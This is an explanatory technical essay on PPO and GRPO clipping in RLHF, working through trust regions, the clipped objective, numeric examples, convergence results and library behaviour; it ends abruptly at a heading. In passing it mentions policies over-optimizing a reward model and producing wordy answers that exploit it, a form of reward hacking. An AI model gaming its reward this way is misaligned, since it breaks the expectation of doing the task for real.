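# Do hard clipping boundaries in RLHF cause abrupt policy updates and unstable training?

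## What is clipping in RLHF, and what is it meant to prevent?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. The model writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to write more responses like the highly rated ones. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses a limit called clipping to keep a single batch of responses from changing the model too much. Once training has raised or lowered a word's probability far enough in response to its rating, PPO stops pushing it further in that direction. Several research groups now argue that this abrupt cutoff causes problems and that a gradual limit would make training steadier.

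### From human judgments to a reward

The best-known version of the recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers written by hired labelers. The labelers then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. The difference between two responses' scores gives the log-odds that a labeler would prefer one to the other, so a labeler would prefer a response that scores 1 point higher about 73% of the time. In the last stage, the fine-tuned model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and PPO adjusted the fine-tuned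 model to score higher. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters.

Clipping is used in that last stage. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, this rule for choosing tokens is called the policy. The policy's entropy measures how widely the probability is spread. It is high when many tokens have a real chance of being drawn and close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability. People who run this training watch entropy closely because a sudden change often accompanies a failing run.

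The policy gradient is the basic method for improving a policy from rewards. For each token in a response, it changes the model's parameters θ in proportion to

A · ∇ log π(token | text so far)

where π is the probability under the policy. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that token more likely. A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better than expected the response or token turned out. A positive advantage raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it. Subtracting the expectation matters because a raw reward mixes the quality of the response with the difficulty of the prompt; the subtraction removes much of that noise and leaves the average gradient unchanged. PPO gets its expectation from yet another network, the value function, which predicts the reward still to come at each token.

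### Old data and the probability ratio

Strictly, the policy gradient is valid only for responses that the current policy generated, so a batch of responses is out of date after one update. Generating a new batch after every update would be slow. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reasoning model may need 10,000 to 100,000 tokens or more for one answer, which makes generation the bottleneck. Trainers therefore take multiple gradient steps on each batch, commonly up to four. Some systems also run generation and training at the same time on separate machines, so a response may come from a version of the model several updates old.

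The data are then off-policy: a different version of the policy produced them. The standard correction is the probability ratio,

r = π(token) under the current policy ÷ π(token) under the old policy

where the old policy is the version that wrote the batch. Multiplying each old sample by its ratio makes the batch stand in for one that the current policy would have written. Suppose that only three tokens are possible at some point in a response.

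| Next token | Old policy | Current policy | Ratio r | Count in 100 old samples | Count after weighting by r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 50 | 55 |
| no | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 30 | 30 |
| maybe | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 20 | 15 |

If "yes" earns a reward of 1 and the other tokens earn 0, the old policy's average reward is 0.50. Weighting the old policy's samples gives the current policy's average reward, 0.55, without generating new responses.

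The correction becomes less reliable as the two policies diverge. If training raised a token's probability from 1% to 50%, a hundred samples from the old policy would contain about one example of it, and that example would have to count as fifty. The ratio for a single token also doesn't correct for differences in the text before it. The new policy would have written different text up to that point, but the batch contains only what the old policy wrote.

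### Trust regions

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) addresses how far a policy can move before its old data stop being reliable, and PPO later borrowed from its answer. The paper starts from the surrogate objective, the average of r · A over the batch. At the old policy, the surrogate and the true expected reward have the same slope, so any small enough step that improves one improves the other. Determining how small the step must be requires a measure of distance between policies.

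Two distances recur throughout this literature. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. In the three-token example it is ½ × (0.05 + 0 + 0.05) = 0.05, meaning that 5% of the probability has moved from one token to another. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence instead averages the logarithm of the proportional change, with the old probabilities as weights:

KL = 0.50 · ln(0.50/0.55) + 0.30 · ln(0.30/0.30) + 0.20 · ln(0.20/0.15) ≈ 0.010

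KL depends on the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, so it grows without limit as the probability of a token that used to have some chance falls toward zero. It also depends on which policy comes first, though *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the guarantee below holds in either direction. By Pinsker's inequality, the square of total variation is at most half of KL (here 0.0025 against 0.005), so a cap on KL also caps total variation.

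With these in hand, Schulman and colleagues proved that

true performance of the new policy ≥ surrogate − C · (largest KL at any point in the text)

where C = 4 · A_max · γ/(1−γ)², A_max is the largest absolute advantage, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Any update that raises the right-hand side is sure not to make the policy worse. The trouble is that C is so large that the steps it permits are tiny. For language models it is worse than large. They normally use no discounting, so γ is 1 and C is infinite.

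*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of the bound for language models. Its penalty is 2 · R_max · T(T−1) times the square of the largest total variation between the old and new next-token probabilities, for rewards up to R_max and responses of up to T tokens. With 1,000 tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, a total variation of just 0.1% gives a penalty of about 2, while the largest possible improvement in reward is 1. The paper also gives a bound based on average distance, which is tighter for long responses. The theory is still more useful for explaining why updates should be small than for choosing their size.

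TRPO, the practical algorithm from 2015, replaces the penalty with a limit δ on the average KL divergence from the old policy and maximizes the surrogate objective within that limit. The policies within the limit form the trust region. Solving this problem requires information about the curvature of the KL constraint as well as its slope, which takes a lot of computation for a large network.

### The clipped objective

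PPO was an attempt to get TRPO's stability out of ordinary gradient steps. Its designers had seen what happens without any limit: repeated steps on the same data often led, they reported, to "destructively large policy updates". Instead of constraining the whole distribution, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, changed the surrogate for each sampled token to

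min( r · A, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε) · A )

The clip function returns r when r lies between the two clipping boundaries and returns the nearer boundary otherwise. With the suggested ε of 0.2, the boundaries are 0.8 and 1.2. When r is between them, the two terms inside the minimum are equal and the token gets its ordinary gradient. When r is outside them, there are four cases, which are easiest to follow with an advantage of +1 or −1.

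| Advantage | Ratio | r · A | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2, a constant | No gradient |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7, varies with r | Full gradient, upward |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8, a constant | No gradient |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3, varies with r | Full gradient, downward |

When the clipped objective is constant for a token, its gradient is zero. This happens only when the token's probability has already moved past a boundary in the direction its advantage pushes it, meaning that a token with positive advantage is already much more likely, or one with negative advantage is already much less likely. If the probability has moved the opposite way, perhaps because of updates to other tokens, the token keeps its full gradient, however large the change.

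The minimum preserves this one-sidedness. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) found that clipping performed extremely badly without it. Every token outside the range then lost its gradient, including those that needed to move back inside it.

Qi and colleagues write the same rule as a gradient weight, a number that multiplies each token's gradient. The weight is 1 for tokens that PPO keeps and 0 for tokens it drops. Critics of hard clipping object to the jump from 1 to 0 at the boundary.

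On the first gradient step after a fresh batch, clipping has no effect because the current and old policies are the same, so every ratio is 1. Clipping can begin at the second step, or earlier if the batch was already stale when it arrived. It can also begin early because of training-inference mismatch, where the software that generates text and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same model.

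The original evidence that clipping works comes from simulated robots. The PPO team trained policies on seven control tasks, three times each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was −0.39 without any limit, and 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70 with clipping at ε of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Subtracting a KL penalty from the surrogate instead, which limits updates smoothly, gave between 0.62 and 0.74 depending on the settings. One task, a running cheetah, accounts for the negative average, so −0.39 exaggerates how badly unlimited updates did on the other tasks. Even so, having a limit affected the scores far more than the choice of limit did.

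It is less clear how much of this carries over to language models. The robot policies were small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. A language model starts RLHF after long pretraining, so it already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that destructively large updates are much less likely from this starting point.

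### What clipping leaves unbounded

The 2017 paper claimed that clipping "removes the incentive" for moving the ratio outside the interval, not that it prevents the ratio from moving there. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) likewise describes clipping as a limit on the surrogate's incentive that does not bound the ratio or the KL divergence.

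Wang and colleagues set the upper boundary at 1.2 and found that the largest ratios exceeded 4 on almost all of their control tasks. All tokens, or actions in their case, share the same network parameters, so an update that makes one more likely can also push the ratio of a clipped one further past the boundary. In a count over a million samples, the condition for the overall update to push a ratio outward in this way held for 25% to 45% of them, depending on the task. Momentum also contributes, because optimizers that carry over part of earlier updates keep moving in a direction after the gradient in that direction has disappeared.

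Keeping the ratio in range would not keep the policy close to the old one either. The ratio covers only the sampled token, and *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the probabilities of tokens the old policy did not draw can still shift. In the three-token example, if the old policy drew "yes", the probability of "yes" could stay at 0.50 while "maybe" falls from 0.20 to 0.0001 and "no" rises by the difference. The ratio for "yes" would be exactly 1, so PPO would clip nothing, yet the KL divergence would be about 1.4, well over a hundred times the earlier figure. Wang and colleagues proved more generally that, with three or more possible actions, KL can be infinite while the sampled ratio stays inside the boundaries.

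Clipping can therefore remove a gradient that would have done no harm, and it can also miss a large change in the policy.

### GRPO and verifiable rewards

Most recent work on clipping uses a variant of PPO called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper. GRPO keeps the clipped objective but drops the value function. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and the advantage of a response is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. In *Lecture 3* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert gives an example with four responses that score 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. Their advantages would be about +1.4, −1.4, +0.3 and −0.3. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, but each has its own ratio, so training can clip one token and not the next.

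GRPO is usually used for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward comes from a program instead of the reward model trained on human preferences that RLHF uses. The program might compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run tests on code. The algorithms carry over unchanged, so researchers often discuss RLVR and RLHF together, and most recent experiments on clipping use RLVR. Its rewards are also more dependable than learned ones, which affects a second limit on the policy that readers often confuse with clipping.

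### Clipping and the KL penalty

An RLHF run typically limits the policy in two ways at once. Clipping is about distance from the old policy, which wrote the current batch and which the trainer replaces as soon as a new batch comes in. The KL penalty is about distance from the reference model, a copy of the policy that the trainer freezes before reinforcement learning begins. In its common form the penalty reduces the reward to

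reward − β · log( π under the current policy ÷ π under the reference model )

where β sets its strength. Ouyang and colleagues added it to keep the policy from over-optimizing the reward model, that is, from finding responses that score well without being good. Ahmadian and colleagues call it crucial, since models trained without it become less coherent.

Clipping and the KL penalty can't replace each other. The ratio used for clipping resets to 1 with each batch, so even if clipping held a token's ratio to 1.2 every time, ten batches could multiply the token's probability by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6. The KL penalty accounts for that gradual drift, but it allows a large change within one batch as long as the reward gained outweighs the penalty.

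Lambert writes that many reasoning projects using RLVR have turned off the KL penalty entirely because there is no reward model to exploit. Clipping is then often the only explicit limit on how far the policy moves, so any fault in it can affect training more.

### Three claims in one

The claim that hard clipping causes abrupt updates and unstable training depends on several smaller claims, more than one of which could be false. The first is that something jumps at the clipping boundary, and the gradient weight does. But a jump in one token's gradient need not cause a jump in the model, because each update averages over many thousands of tokens and the optimizer smooths and rescales the result before changing the parameters. The next step is to establish whether the jump in gradient weight makes the policy itself move abruptly, and whether this happens often enough to matter.

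Even if hard clipping causes abrupt policy updates, it may not make training unstable, because a policy can move sharply and recover within a few steps. The instability that worries practitioners is collapse, a lasting fall in reward or accuracy during a run. Collapse has other possible causes, including stale data and the training-inference mismatch, so a collapse in a run that uses hard clipping does not by itself show that the clipping caused it.

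## What changes abruptly at a clipping boundary?

At a clipping boundary, a token's gradient weight drops from 1 to 0. With an upper boundary of 1.2, for example, PPO pushes up the probability of a token with a positive advantage at full strength when the ratio is 1.199 and not at all when it is 1.201. In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this brittle because a small change in the ratio "can abruptly switch a token's gradient from active to zero". They say the same of a rule from Qi and colleagues that drops a token once its probability has shifted by a fixed absolute amount, so their objection applies to all-or-nothing limits in general, not only to limits on the ratio.

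Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, call the discontinuity the core issue with clipping. They argue that PPO and GRPO optimize the advantage without constraint inside the boundaries and have no gradient beyond them. They blame this combination for wordy answers that exploit the reward, loss of abilities learned in pretraining, entropy collapse, and unstable training. Dwyer, Sobey and Chapman (2026), in *It's Not You, It's Clipping*, list three problems with clipping: it creates gradient discontinuities, discards information, and can keep the model from finding better policies.

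That is a lot to hang on one jump, and some of it has little to do with the jump.

### A kink in the objective

With an advantage of +1, the clipped objective equals the ratio r up to the boundary at 1.2 and stays at 1.2 beyond it. As r goes from 1.199 to 1.201, the objective rises only from 1.199 to 1.2, so its value doesn't jump, but its slope changes abruptly from 1 to 0 at the boundary.

The policy also doesn't jump at a clipping boundary. A language model's probabilities are a continuous function of its parameters, so a small enough change in the parameters changes the probabilities only slightly, even across the boundary.

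Kinks are common in machine learning. Huang, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*, show that PPO's clipped objective has the same gradient, apart from its sign, as a weighted version of the hinge loss,

|A| · max(0, ε − sign(A) · (r − 1))

The hinge loss, best known from support vector machines, is a standard loss for training classifiers. Each example contributes a gradient until it is on the correct side of the dividing line by a set margin, where the loss has a kink and the gradient drops to zero. In PPO, the sign of the advantage corresponds to the correct label and ε to the margin. Support vector machines are not generally considered prone to collapse because of this kink, but they train on fixed data, unlike a language model in reinforcement learning.

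The update jumps at a clipping boundary. A gradient step moves the parameters by the learning rate times the gradient, so two nearly identical models on opposite sides of the boundary can receive quite different updates.

### One token under two rules

An example with one token and one parameter, θ, shows how large that effect is. The token's probability is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and θ starts at 0, so the old probability is 0.5. The advantage is +1, the clipping boundary is r = 1.2 and the learning rate is 0.5. Without any limit, each step adds 0.5 · r · (1 − probability) to θ. Hard clipping multiplies this step by 1 below the boundary and by 0 above it. Çağatan and colleagues replace clipping with a quadratic penalty, which here multiplies the step by 1 − (r − 1)/0.2.

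| Steps taken | Ratio, hard clipping | Weight for next step | Ratio, quadratic penalty | Weight for next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.124 | 1 | 1.124 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1.243 | 0 | 1.170 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1.243 | 0 | 1.188 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 1.243 | 0 | 1.195 | 0.03 |

The first step is the same under both rules because the ratio starts at 1. The ratio is still inside the boundary after that step, so hard clipping allows a second full step, which takes the ratio to 1.243. The gradient then becomes zero, and the token stays outside the boundary permanently. The penalty cuts the second step by more than half, and the ratio rises gradually to 1.2 without crossing it.

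In this example, the abrupt change is that the token's ratio stops rising. Under hard clipping, it rises by 0.124, then by 0.119, and then not at all. The ratio overshoots the boundary because clipping doesn't shorten the step that crosses it. A smaller learning rate reduces the overshoot. At a rate of 0.05, the ratio crosses the boundary on the seventeenth step and stops at about 1.207.

The brittleness that Yao and colleagues describe appears when two copies of the token start a step at ratios of 1.199 and 1.201. At a learning rate of 0.5, hard clipping moves the first copy to 1.311 and leaves the second at 1.201, so the gap between them grows from 0.002 to 0.11. The quadratic penalty leaves both copies within 0.001 of the limit. At a learning rate of 0.05, the gap under hard clipping is only about 0.01, so the sensitivity is real but roughly proportional to the size of the step.

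A rule with a continuous gradient weight can also move the policy abruptly when steps are long. At a learning rate of 2, the first step takes the ratio to 1.46 under both hard clipping and the quadratic penalty. Hard clipping leaves it there. The quadratic penalty takes it back to 0.98 on the second step and up to 1.48 on the third, and it keeps swinging between those two values.

### Three faults that often go together

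The three faults that critics find in hard clipping are easier to judge separately, because a change to the algorithm can fix one without fixing another, and can even make another worse. Critics tend to present all three as a single fault.

The **jump** is the switch from 1 to 0, which makes the next step sensitive to which side of the boundary a token is on.

While a token is beyond the boundary, hard clipping discards the information it still carries about which responses earned high rewards. This information would also be lost if the weight faded gradually to zero. Dwyer and colleagues are most concerned with this problem. To fix it, they mix a share α of the old policy's probability into the current one before computing the ratio, which gives every token a gradient weight of 1 − α however far it has moved.

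Once a token's probability has moved past the clipping boundary, the token gets no gradient back toward its old probability. *QUATRO* (Lee, Lyou and colleagues, 2026) calls this gradient masking, in which clipped samples no longer give the corrective feedback that would return the policy to the trust region. This matters because shared parameters and momentum can keep changing the token's probability after its own gradient is gone.

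Momentum can keep moving a token's ratio well past the boundary after clipping removes its gradient. For the same token, with a learning rate of 0.05 and an optimizer that adds 90% of the previous step to each new one, the ratio passes the boundary on the sixth step, at about 1.22. Hard clipping then removes the gradient, but the accumulated momentum carries the ratio to about 1.63. Under the quadratic penalty, the ratio also overshoots, but it peaks at about 1.30 and comes back toward 1.2. The drift under hard clipping is several times larger than the overshoot that the jump caused, although a lone token exaggerates the effect because thousands of other gradients in a real batch soon redirect the momentum.

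The remedies people have tried fix different faults. The next table gives the gradient weight of a token with a positive advantage at three ratios, with ε = 0.2 wherever a rule uses it. Rollback, from Wang and colleagues' 2019 paper, reverses the gradient beyond the boundary.

| Rule | r = 1.19 | r = 1.21 | r = 1.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard clipping | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rollback, strength 0.3 | 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
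| Probability smoothing, α = 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Quadratic penalty | 0.05 | −0.05 | −1 |

Probability smoothing and the quadratic penalty both remove the jump. Smoothing also keeps the signal, but it still pushes a token outward at 1.40 and has no restoring gradient. The quadratic penalty pulls the token back, but past the boundary it works against the reward signal that Dwyer and colleagues want to keep. Some papers list both the lost signal and the missing restoring gradient as faults of clipping, but no rule can fix both for the same token at once, because keeping the signal pushes the token outward and a restoring gradient pulls it inward.

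Rollback is the most informative case because it supplies a restoring gradient while making the jump larger, from 1 to −0.3 instead of from 1 to 0. If the jump destabilized training, rollback should do worse than ordinary clipping. Wang and colleagues tested it on six simulated control tasks with ten runs each, and it did much better than PPO on four of them. On Walker2d, a walking robot, the average reward late in training was 3,850 with rollback and 3,276 with PPO. Rollback also left far fewer ratios out of range. The gains on Atari games were not significant, and the paper's appendix lists a wider clipping range for most of the rollback runs, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Still, the results are evidence that the missing restoring gradient did more harm than the jump on the control tasks.

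Lee and colleagues offer a more direct observation for language models. They trained with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that computes one ratio for a whole response (the geometric mean of its token ratios) and clips the response as a unit. When they raised the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, or took up to five optimization steps on each batch, performance became unstable and fell, while the share of clipped responses rose sharply. They conclude that responses outside the limit contribute to the instability, since nothing moves them back inside it. But a higher learning rate and repeated steps on the same batch also make the policy drift further from the one that wrote the batch. That drift would raise the clipped share and could hurt performance by itself, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

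### From one token to the whole model

A token's gradient drops to zero when it crosses its clipping boundary, but the tokens in a batch cross at different times, so their total gradient changes more gradually. Suppose 1,000 tokens have positive advantages, equal gradients before clipping, and ratios spread evenly between 1.1 and 1.3. An update that raises every ratio by 0.001 takes about five of the 500 tokens still below 1.2 past that boundary, which reduces the sum of the active gradients by only 1%.

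*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. Although the clipped objective has kinks for individual samples, its average over all samples the old policy could produce is differentiable at any parameter setting where the samples exactly on an active boundary have zero total probability.

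Averaging helps less when many tokens cross the boundary together. This could happen if a phrase occurs in most of the successful responses to a prompt, since the copies share parameters and appear in similar contexts, so their probability ratios rise together. Two other features of ordinary training then limit the effect. Learning rates are small (Lee and colleagues' baseline was one millionth), and many implementations cap the norm of the batch gradient, which is its overall length, by scaling the whole gradient down without changing its direction before the optimizer applies it. This cap is also called gradient clipping, but it doesn't involve the probability ratio.

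A mass crossing could do harm by changing the direction of the update. For example, if 60 tokens in a batch each push a parameter up by one unit and 50 each push it down by one unit, the net push is +10. If one update then takes 20 of the upward tokens past their boundaries, the net push becomes −10. The parameter now moves the other way, although no token's advantage has changed and no ratio needs to have moved far. A cap on the gradient's norm wouldn't prevent this. Under the quadratic penalty, the same 20 tokens would have had weights near zero before they crossed, so the balance would still have shifted, but over several steps.

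Not every imbalance is harmful. If the same token in the same context appears in both good and bad responses and its ratio has risen above 1.2, clipping removes the gradients from copies with positive advantages and keeps those from copies with negative ones. The remaining gradients push the probability back down, whereas a single clipped token has no gradient to restore it. The risk is greater across different contexts, where the surviving gradients need not point back toward the old policy.

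Lee and colleagues describe an imbalance that develops more slowly. As a batch gets more updates, training repeatedly reinforces a few responses with the highest relative advantages, while clipping suppresses updates to responses that have moved far from the old policy, including improbable ones that might have been informative. The model concentrates on fewer answers and its entropy falls. Because this effect depends on which samples clipping excludes and for how long, it would be much the same if their weights faded to zero over a short interval instead of jumping there. It therefore supports the criticism that clipping discards useful signal more than the criticism that the cutoff is abrupt.

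The jump can therefore change the policy abruptly, but only if steps are long, tokens cross the boundary together, or a batch's positive and negative gradients nearly cancel. All three are plausible in a language model, but how often they happen has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from the kink alone.

### What simulated robots showed in 2019 and 2020

Before clipping was used in language models, Wang and colleagues showed that it bounds neither the ratio nor the KL divergence. On three of their tasks, over 30% of the ratios were outside the range of 0.8 to 1.2 by the end of a batch's updates. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) later proposed that keeping ratios within a looser range, 0.5 to 2, would be enough to enforce a trust region in total variation. Wang and colleagues' largest ratios were above 4, which is outside that range too.

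They still concluded that clipping was necessary, even though it did not keep every ratio within the range. When they widened the range to 0.4–1.6 or removed clipping, the largest ratios and KL divergences grew much further, rewards fluctuated dramatically, and training failed on all the tasks.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) reached a different conclusion in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*. They noticed that the standard PPO code contained nine features that the original paper barely mentioned or left out. These included rescaling the rewards, lowering the learning rate during training, initializing the networks in a particular way, and capping the gradient's norm. They trained at least 80 agents for each combination of algorithm and task, with and without such features.

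| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with extras | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without extras | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with extras, no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

The extras mattered more than the choice between PPO's clipped step and TRPO's constrained one. PPO with the extras but no clipping was clearly worse than full PPO on Walker2d, somewhat worse on Hopper and about equal on Humanoid. It beat PPO with clipping but no extras on all three tasks.

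Step size is a likely reason that clipping was indispensable in one study and optional in the other. Engstrom and colleagues tuned each algorithm separately, and the policy learning rates they chose without clipping were between 5 and 7.5 times smaller than those for standard PPO. Their unclipped runs also capped the gradient's norm. Small steps can provide much of the effect of clipping, at least when they are tuned for that purpose.

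Engstrom and colleagues also point out that clipping has no effect on a batch's first step, so the optimizer's learning rate and momentum determine how far the policy moves before clipping can act. In their Humanoid runs, both versions of PPO consistently exceeded the ratio limit while keeping the average KL divergence small. Both used the same clipped objective, but KL rose throughout training in the version without the extras, while in the version with them it peaked halfway through and then fell. The researchers suspected that this dependence on the optimizer is part of why PPO is so sensitive to its settings.

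The numbers come from small control networks, but the practical lesson is still taught. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook that covers training up to reasoning models, advises tracking the approximate KL divergence during a run because it can reveal destructive policy movement "even with clipping".

### What the convergence proofs cover

Several proofs show that training can converge despite the kink, although the optimizer could in principle keep hopping back and forth across it. Jin, Li and Wang (2024), in *On Stationary Point Convergence of PPO-CLIP*, prove that PPO with clipping converges to a stationary point, a setting of the parameters at which the gradient of the expected reward is zero. Their proof explicitly handles the non-smoothness of clipping. Huang and colleagues prove a stronger result for a variant of PPO, which converges to the best possible policy at a rate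 that the clipping range changes only by a constant factor. The variant first computes an improved policy directly and then fits a two-layer network to it, whereas ordinary PPO adjusts the network by gradient steps.

Related work supports this. *Adam Converges in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) covers Adam, the optimizer that PPO implementations commonly use, and applies to objectives with kinks in general. *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), which adapts PPO's objective to planning in control problems, bases its convergence proof on the fact that the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same slope at the current policy. Clipping therefore has no first-order effect until the policy has moved some distance.

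*An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt et al., 2026) shows that the gap between the clipped gradient and the true policy gradient is at most a constant times the distance between the current and old parameters. The clipped gradient may still jump within that bound, but it stays close to the true gradient while the current parameters are close to the old ones.

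Su and colleagues bound the squared error due to clipping by a quantity proportional to

κ · (1 + 1/ε)²

where κ is a limit on the average KL divergence from the old policy. (They write δ for the clipping range that is ε here.) The form of the bound has a simple explanation. A given KL divergence limits how many samples can have ratios far from 1, so it also limits how many clipping can affect. If the boundaries are closer to 1, the same divergence allows more samples to lie beyond them. Narrowing the range from 0.2 to 0.1 multiplies the bound by about 3.4. A tighter clipping range is therefore not automatically the more cautious choice, though Su and colleagues caution that this is a property of their upper bound, and the actual error may behave differently.

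These theorems don't guarantee stability for language models. Su and colleagues assume that the KL divergence stays within κ at every step, which clipping does not ensure, and they state that their guarantees don't extend to language-model fine-tuning as people implement it. Döring and colleagues analyze a symmetric rule that drops every sample outside the range, whether its advantage is positive or negative. The same rule failed on all of Wang and colleagues' control tasks. An algorithm that provably converges under suitable step sizes can still fail badly under the step sizes people use.

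## How often does the boundary affect training?

Hard clipping can affect a token only after its ratio reaches a boundary, which never happens in some training runs. If the trainer takes only one gradient step on each fresh batch, every ratio is 1, so reducing ε from 0.2 to 0.02 would have no effect.

In early 2025, TRL, an open-source training library from Hugging Face, made one update per batch. It therefore left the clipped term out of the GRPO loss, as an early version of the *TRL documentation* explains.

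Runs with one update per batch can still collapse. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. With one update per batch, the model improved at first, then collapsed within 800 steps and drifted far from the reference model. Clipping removed no gradients, so the boundary can't have caused this collapse. The researchers attribute it to the lack of any working limit on the policy.

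### What moves the ratio away from 1

The clipping boundary can affect training when the trainer takes several steps on the same responses, which is the simplest case. It can also do so when the trainer splits the batch into mini-batches and takes one step on each.

Clipping has a slightly different effect in the two cases. When responses are reused, a token's own earlier gradients help move it to the boundary, so the token has already influenced the policy by the time clipping removes its gradient. With mini-batches, each response is used for only one step. If a token is already past the boundary at that step, updates on other responses moved it there, and clipping removes the only gradient it would have contributed.

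*Two Clocks* (Li, Quan and colleagues, 2026) measured how clipping builds up within a batch. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with GRPO, splitting each batch into eight mini-batches and taking one step on each. No tokens were clipped on the first step, but the share of clipped tokens rose after that. It rose faster in large batches, which were trained at higher learning rates. From the fourth step on, the share was two to four times as high in a batch of 4,096 responses as in a batch of 512. Eight steps per batch is not extreme, as DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, takes 16 according to Li and colleagues.

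Stale data from asynchronous training, where generation and training run at the same time, can move ratios away from 1 before the first step. *BAPO* (2025) found that staler data in GRPO runs led to more clipped tokens, a steeper fall in entropy and less stable training. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) found that when the trainer kept reusing one set of responses, a growing share of tokens fell outside the clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2.

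The training-inference mismatch can move the ratio even when the trainer takes one step per batch on fresh data. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) describes such runs, in which only the difference between the generating and training software moved the ratio. The difference can be larger when the generating software stores numbers in 8 bits and the training software in 16. Many trainers avoid most of the problem by recomputing the old probabilities with the training software, but some noise can remain. Li and colleagues found that grouping the same responses differently for the two calculations moved about one ratio in a hundred by 3% to 13% or more. In the runs where they left this noise in, no token reached a boundary on the first step. In their other runs, they removed the noise by keeping the groups identical.

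Mixture-of-experts models make these problems worse. Such a model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single gradient update to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model changed roughly 10% of the experts active on the same response. A small change in parameters can therefore change a token's probability abruptly even without clipping, whereas in ordinary networks the probability changes smoothly.

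Even so, most ratios stay close to 1. *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) plots the ratios of more than a billion tokens from off-policy mini-batches. They are sharply concentrated near 1, with a wider spread in a mixture-of-experts model than in a dense one.

### One recipe, two libraries

The software used to run a published recipe can determine whether anything is clipped. Çağatan and colleagues compared two open-source libraries, TRL and verl. Both verl and the version of TRL they describe could reuse samples, but only verl could split a batch into mini-batches.

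In verl, a recipe with 1,024 responses per batch, mini-batches of 256, and one pass over the data takes four gradient steps per batch, and clipping can start at the second. In that version of TRL, the same recipe took one step on the whole batch, with every ratio at 1, so nothing was clipped. TRL has since added a setting, steps_per_generation, that splits the batch. Hugging Face now warns that changing how the ratio works makes no difference unless this setting or sample reuse takes training off-policy. You therefore can't tell whether clipping affected a run just from knowing that it used GRPO with ε = 0.2.

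Drift from reusing a batch seems more dangerous than drift from splitting it. In verl, Çağatan and colleagues split a batch into as many as eight parts without a collapse, but GRPO became unstable when they used the same batch about eight times. Using each batch four times was safe on its own, but became unsafe in some runs when they also split the batch into more parts.

### The 2024 result on RLHF

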